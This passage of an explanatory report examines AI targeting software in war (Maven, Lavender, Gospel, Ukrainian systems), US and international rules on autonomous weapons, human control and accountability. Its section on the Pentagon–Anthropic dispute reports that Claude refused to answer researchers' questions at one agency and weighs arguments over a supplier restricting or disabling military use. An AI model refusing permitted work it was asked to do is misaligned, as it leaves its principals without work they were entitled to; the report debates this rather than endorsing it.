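Maven's role is clearer in an earlier case, the October 2019 American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the result.

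The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, but the two sides still disagree about whether the vehicle was hostile. Detecting an unexpected vehicle during a raid can increase the danger to civilians if a commander mistakes it for an approaching enemy, but it can also save soldiers' lives if the vehicle does carry fighters.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six of them about a program called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, based on features they shared with known members. At one stage its list contained 37,000 names.

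According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names before the army approved wide use of the list. They judged that Lavender had correctly identified a person's links to Hamas in 90% of cases. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

This is one of the few published error rates for a targeting system in wartime use, but it measures only the share of listed people whom staff judged to have no such link. It leaves out members of armed groups whom the program missed. It also depends on how the staff decided who belonged to Hamas, which the officers did not explain in detail. If the staff relied on the same intercepted communications or old records as the program, both could have made the same mistakes. Correctly identifying a person also does not establish whether they were in the building when a bomb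 hit it, or who else was there.

One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and called himself "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. According to +972, reviewers used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male relative, a police officer or someone with a fighter's old telephone. The officers' account is therefore the strongest reported example of human approval with little chance of catching an error, though it describes how some of them worked at one stage of the war and may not apply to every unit.

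The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling The Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the program as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. The dispute is partly about what to call the program, since a database that compares sources can also produce a ranked list. The important disagreement is over whether staff treated an entry on the list as grounds for an attack, and neither the officers nor the military has published records that could settle it.

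Unlike Lavender, which identifies people, Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military has acknowledged using Gospel and presents it as a way to produce targets quickly for an analyst to review. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that a machine had generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously. About half of the new targets were attacked. According to Airwars, Israeli officers have compared the process to a "mass assassination factory". Kochavi's figures measure output, and nobody has published an error rate for Gospel. Israel has never officially accepted that it killed civilians in strikes that used AI to identify the target.

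### Ukrainian experience

Ukraine has been a harder test of image recognition because both armies hide vehicles, build decoys and jam radio signals. After the Russian invasion of 2022, the United States gave Ukrainian forces a "basic" version of Maven to help them identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars describes the results as mixed, partly because of snow, dense foliage and decoys. The same conditions reduced accuracy in tests of recognition software, but neither the tests nor the battlefield reports show how often today's versions fail at the front.

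Both sides also use tanks of the same Soviet designs, so a vehicle's position relative to the front line may be a better clue to its owner than its shape, at least until one side breaks through.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has connected its own recognition software, Avengers, to the video component of Delta, the shared battlefield map. In 2024 the ministry said that Avengers detected about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. This figure does not show how many of these detections were false, and it may count the same tank more than once if several drones film it on different days.

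Recognition software on the drones themselves has a more limited role. In many cases a pilot chooses a target on the video, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it during the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though this estimate does not come from a controlled trial. The gain comes mostly from not losing the target, so if the pilot has mistaken a friendly truck for a Russian one, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the friendly truck.

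The war has also given Ukraine training data that no test range could provide. Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage. Engineers can use this footage to retrain software on the camouflage, weather and damaged vehicles of the same front. That should make the training data more like what the software encounters in use, though an opponent can change its camouflage faster than engineers can label new video. The war "became our laboratory", according to the commander of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to support Ukraine.

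### Finding threats sooner and sparing civilians

Supporters of these systems can argue that the realistic alternative is human targeting with old data. Nobody has blamed AI for the Kabul strike of 2021. In the mid-2010s, some American data on places in Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. Starting in 2017, analysts spent more than a year updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea. Software that searched new images for signs of changed use could do much of this work continuously, and might have prompted someone to recheck the Minab site before the war.

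Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag doubtful sites for a person to examine. The Pentagon introduced a project of this kind, using AI agents, in 2026. Such checks are probably the strongest argument for automation in ground targeting, because they would be used to find reasons not to strike. The task also suits the technology, since a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, while a missed school may lead to deaths. The checks would still fail where public maps are wrong or out of date, and they would help little if staff treated the absence of a warning as proof that a target was valid.

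Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. In an interview carried by techyes, Manson said that many of the military operators who worked with Maven wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The operators' motives and the company's statement provide some further support for the claim that Maven reduces harm, but they do not measure its results.

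There is better evidence that the software finds things sooner. It detected a vehicle at Barisha that people had missed, and it cut the time needed to prepare target lists for Iran from hours to minutes. Finding a rocket launcher ten minutes earlier could save everyone within its range. But no public record shows how many attacks forces prevented this way, and they would be hard to count because nobody can observe what a destroyed launcher would have done.

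A fair comparison would match strikes that used the software with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same period. The main obstacle is the lack of a full record of which strikes used it, though a partial one may already exist. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If targeting staff copied the notice into each strike's file, investigators could at least tell which deaths to examine for a software error.

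## Legal and policy documents: who must decide and who answers for errors

The planners of the Minab strike had legal duties to check the target first, and the same duties would have applied if recognition software had proposed the target. Treaties, military directives and contracts set out such duties. These documents are good evidence of what governments have promised and whom they intend to hold responsible, but not of whether anyone carries out the duties.

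### What the law requires of an identification

The law of armed conflict protects civilians, civilian property and people who can no longer fight, but its targeting rules do not protect a force from its own side. A mistaken attack on a friendly jet is therefore mainly a matter for rules of engagement, safety rules and military discipline, whereas an attack on an airliner or a school also raises questions under the law of armed conflict.

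The fullest text is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law. The Turkish outlet Anews notes that these rules require attackers to avoid disproportionate civilian harm as well as identify the target.

The rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A machine's label usually describes only the object's nature. A commander can't learn from the label "truck" who is using the vehicle, and a site labelled "naval base" may have been one eight years ago but not now.

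The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. It has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* did not accept this presumption until a 2023 revision, which requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops under their command. A ship's crew that believes it is under attack would rely on that kind of argument.

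The protocol does not specify how much doubt is too much, so nobody can translate the rule directly into a score threshold. A label can also hide the doubt. In the earlier example of NATO's loss tables, a legal adviser who saw only the red symbol could not tell that the contact had a 31% chance of being hostile.

People who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify the target. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A crew with 83 seconds might repeat an IFF query and check whether the contact is climbing, while a staff with months to prepare a strike can obtain a new image. Better software can make this duty more demanding. If a program can compare a target with public maps in seconds, a force that has it will find it harder to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

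Errors are harder to judge when commanders set the pace themselves. They may have good military reasons to hit 1,000 targets in a day, and the law does not forbid it. But if they could have waited an hour for a fresh image of one building, they have a weaker excuse for a mistake than a crew facing an incoming missile.

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. This rule matters most for people who can still stop the attack, so a correction has to reach them to be of use. A correction that an analyst notes in a tool with no link to the targeting database does not reach them. The duty is also harder to fulfil when a network passes on labels quickly but corrections slowly.

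Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state party that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For recognition software, reviewers would need error rates under the conditions where the force plans to use it, and they would have to repeat the review after engineers retrain it. The protocol does not define "means or method", so states can disagree about whether software that only proposes targets needs a review.

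### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on machines that choose targets is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. The examples in this table do not come from the directive.

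| Category | What it does | Example | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | A homing missile fired at a chosen ship | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it | A battery that intercepts missiles unless its crew intervenes | Not for defined kinds of local defence |
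| Autonomous without supervision | Selects and engages targets with no operator able to step in | A drone sent to find and destroy launchers in a valley | Yes, for lethal weapons |

The boundary between the first category and the others depends on what counts as a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An officer who orders a drone to attack "those six tanks" has therefore selected the target. If the officer orders it to attack any tank of that model, the software selects the target, and a recognition error can lead directly to an attack.

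All these weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control or a person in the loop. An officer who studies an area and then releases a weapon to search it can satisfy the requirement without seeing any of the objects the weapon attacks.

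Weapons that need senior review go through it twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary responsible for research in the first review and the under secretary responsible for acquisition in the second. The first review checks that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, the officials check that the military has tested the weapon under realistic conditions, that operators can understand its displays, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, input data and use. Such monitoring would be a sensible defence against the large losses of accuracy that recognition software suffers in new scenes.

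The duties to test weapons, train operators and conduct legal reviews apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. Tests must include adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, sets the standards for operational tests and for collecting data after weapons are fielded. This is a large task, and the office has lost about half its staff.

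Systems that defend installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they are meant to engage equipment, not people. The exemption explicitly includes networked defence in which the weapon is away from the site or platform it protects. This makes sense because a crew may not have time to approve each interception. But Patriot and Aegis, which do this kind of work, were involved in the best-documented cases of aircraft mistaken for missiles. The exemption depends on a weapon's intended use, so a tendency to mislabel aircraft would not by itself trigger the review.

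In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces legislative text that would require the secretary to give notice of waivers.

The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". This clearly covers a missile that locks on to the wrong ship. It may not cover an operator who approves an attack on a truck that software has wrongly labelled a launcher, because the operator did intend to hit that truck.

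### The update ordered in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is meant to speed up the use of AI while keeping it reliable and controllable. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A 2023 law requires the secretary to explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days, so members of Congress may know more than the public.

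The same order called for standard AI testing methods within 120 days and for a classified annex, so outsiders may never see part of the policy.

Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate systems into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. The risk is realistic because people can falsify ship identification broadcasts and design surface patterns that mislead recognition software. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI, while a less detailed House version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. Neither version was certain to pass.

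### Whether decision-support systems escape the rules

The Maven Smart System (MSS) can propose a target and a weapon, but a person orders the strike. The directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems". It also treats identifying targets, drawing an operator's attention to them and ranking selected ones as semi-autonomous functions, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. MSS therefore does not need the senior review, whether it falls outside the directive or counts as semi-autonomous.

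The directive's rules on testing, displays and monitoring apply to MSS if it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, but not if it is outside any weapon system. In the second case, a program that proposes 1,000 targets could in principle face fewer requirements under this directive than the guidance software in one missile, although the Pentagon could require equally thorough tests under other policies.

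CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although the software that directs them increasingly selects targets. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They also want the United States to adopt autonomy faster.

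Their definition would close only part of the gap. Software that proposes a target and waits for approval does not engage anything "without further intervention", so the definition would still exclude it. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include MSS, but it might also include a weather program or a fuel database. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) likewise argues that the definitions need updating and that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

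Defenders of the present rules can reply that the law applies to the attack, whatever tools the attacker used. A commander who accepts a label from MSS has the same duty to verify the target as one who accepts it from an analyst. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that rules of engagement limit how forces use AI, but that the directive sets no specific testing protocols for the technology.

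American forces also follow a detailed targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the revision has new material on reducing civilian harm. It also describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-supported decisions but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

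The reply is convincing about whether an attack is lawful, but weaker about whether the software is good enough to rely on. The duty to verify falls on people planning a particular attack, who cannot measure a program's false-hostile rate in the time they have, so somebody has to measure it beforehand. The Pentagon could require this without classifying MSS as a weapon, by extending the directive's testing and monitoring duties to any software that proposes targets.

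Recent policy on air defence against drones, by contrast, favours speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when drones are attacking a base. But if a sensor mislabels a light aircraft as a drone, even a thoroughly reviewed weapon may shoot down the aircraft.

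### The 2026 Geneva conference and voluntary rules

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A review conference in November 2026 considered what to do with "elements for an instrument" agreed by a group of government experts. Before it opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

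Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block the proposal.

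The compromise gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on "develop". The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, so it may or may not be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement". Anews reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and noted that 163 states had backed such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest. Supporters of binding rules could also take the matter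 to the General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote, but a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join it.

Even a binding treaty might not affect most of the software used for identification. Anews and Human Rights Watch both describe autonomous weapons as systems that select *and* engage targets. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits this description, but a program that labels a building and waits for an officer to order the strike does not. The experts' mandate, as reported, concerns autonomous weapons, though they may also propose other measures, which could cover decision-support software.

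Voluntary texts are broader because they usually cover military AI in general. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for its members' use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. More than 50 states have endorsed a US-led 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which calls for testing, trained personnel and senior oversight of important uses. Both cover MSS. Neither sets a permitted error rate or a penalty, so states can endorse them without changing how their staff check a target.

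### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also set rules through its contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, whose Claude models later served MSS users. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic reportedly asked about the Pentagon's use of the model, which made officials worry that the company might restrict some operations. The Pentagon asked AI suppliers to permit use for "all lawful purposes".

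Anthropic was willing to change its terms but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but argued that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was mainly about who should have the power to rule out a future use.

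On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

The Pentagon's case rests on reliability in combat, since a force that plans around a tool may lose lives if the tool refuses to work during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Officials can also argue that elected leaders, unlike a company, answer for military decisions.

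Anthropic can reply that a developer often knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does, and that refusing an unsafe use is part of selling it responsibly. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). But contractual limits on use offer little lasting protection if the government can change suppliers, as the Pentagon did.

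The two courts reached different results under different laws. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found the designation was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that this law does not require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought it does.

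The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request.

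The presidential memorandum of June 2026 supports the Pentagon's position as a matter of policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. This protects against a sudden shutdown in combat, but it also removes a way for a supplier to stop a use it knows is dangerous.

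### Forms of human control

Governments and campaigners all speak of human control, but they often mean different arrangements. These differ in which identification errors they can stop.

| Form of control | Error it can stop | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | A wrong label that the approver can compare with other evidence | A wrong label that the approver cannot check |
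| Limits on place and time | An attack in an area or period nobody has assessed | A wrong label inside the permitted area |
| Logs | A repeat of the same error, if somebody studies the records | The first error |
| Independent review | A mistake in the targeting team's evidence | A mistake in evidence that both groups use |

Requiring a person to approve each target is the easiest rule to state. Experiments and accidents suggest that people are poor at catching errors this way when they have little time or independent evidence. The rule is also hard to apply during a massed missile attack.

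Limits on where and when a weapon may operate reduce the number of harmless objects that its software can mislabel. Suppose the software mislabels one civilian vehicle in 10,000 as a rocket launcher. On a road with 50,000 civilian vehicles a day, it would make five such mistakes a day. In a closed military area that 500 civilian vehicles enter a day, it would make about one every 20 days. The limit reduces mistakes without improving the software, but it depends on somebody knowing how many civilians are in the area and on that number staying low. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete engagements within the intended area and time or, if they cannot, to stop or request more input.

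Logs are useful only if they record the information investigators need. The directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit the technologies and data sources in weapon systems. If the same rule applied to targeting software, investigators could learn whether the software had influenced a strike. The US military said it could not determine this for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq.

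When a force has time to study a ground target, independent review is probably the best protection against error, provided the reviewers have newer images or a different source. Air defence commanders seldom have that time, but they can still arrange a review of the settings before deployment, including how broadly the software defines a missile.

### Who answers for an error

Under international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including attacks in which they relied on software. Individual responsibility is harder to establish. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, and lawyers disagree about how far recklessness is enough. The UN mission's finding on Minab relied on recklessness.

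Commanders have the clearest duties because they plan or decide on attacks. They can also be criminally responsible for failing to act when they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing war crimes. Operators must use weapons with appropriate care under Directive 3000.09, but an operator who approves a convincing false label in a few seconds may have followed the required procedure. A commander who set the pace of those approvals may deserve more of the blame.

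The people who maintain a targeting database are harder to hold responsible. The duty to verify targets falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, and an analyst who failed to update an entry years earlier did neither. A military could discipline the analyst for neglecting a task, but only if someone had clearly assigned it.

Suppliers answer mainly through their contracts, and Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data in MSS. Victims have little chance of suing them successfully in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the government and companies involved in building Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that American law did not allow such claims over the conduct of combat. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families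 of Iranian victims. No court decided whether the display or the crew was at fault.

The 2026 presidential memorandum states that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable", but in context this refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not specify who is responsible when a database is out of date or a program mislabels a truck. Dividing the tasks in writing before deployment would help more. One named office would keep each database entry current, another would measure the software's errors, and the supplier would have to report the faults it finds.

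### Whether anyone follows the rules

An October 2026 GAO report provides rare evidence of how the Pentagon applies its AI guidelines in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. GAO compared their answers with six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The principles encourage testing and real-time monitoring but are not formal rules.

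Most of the projects had taken at least the first steps to follow the principles, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts for the office that helps teach the principles, but only three were filled in February 2026.

Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own work, so they had a reason to make it look compliant. Even so, three officials could not say whether anyone would watch for errors once their system was in use.
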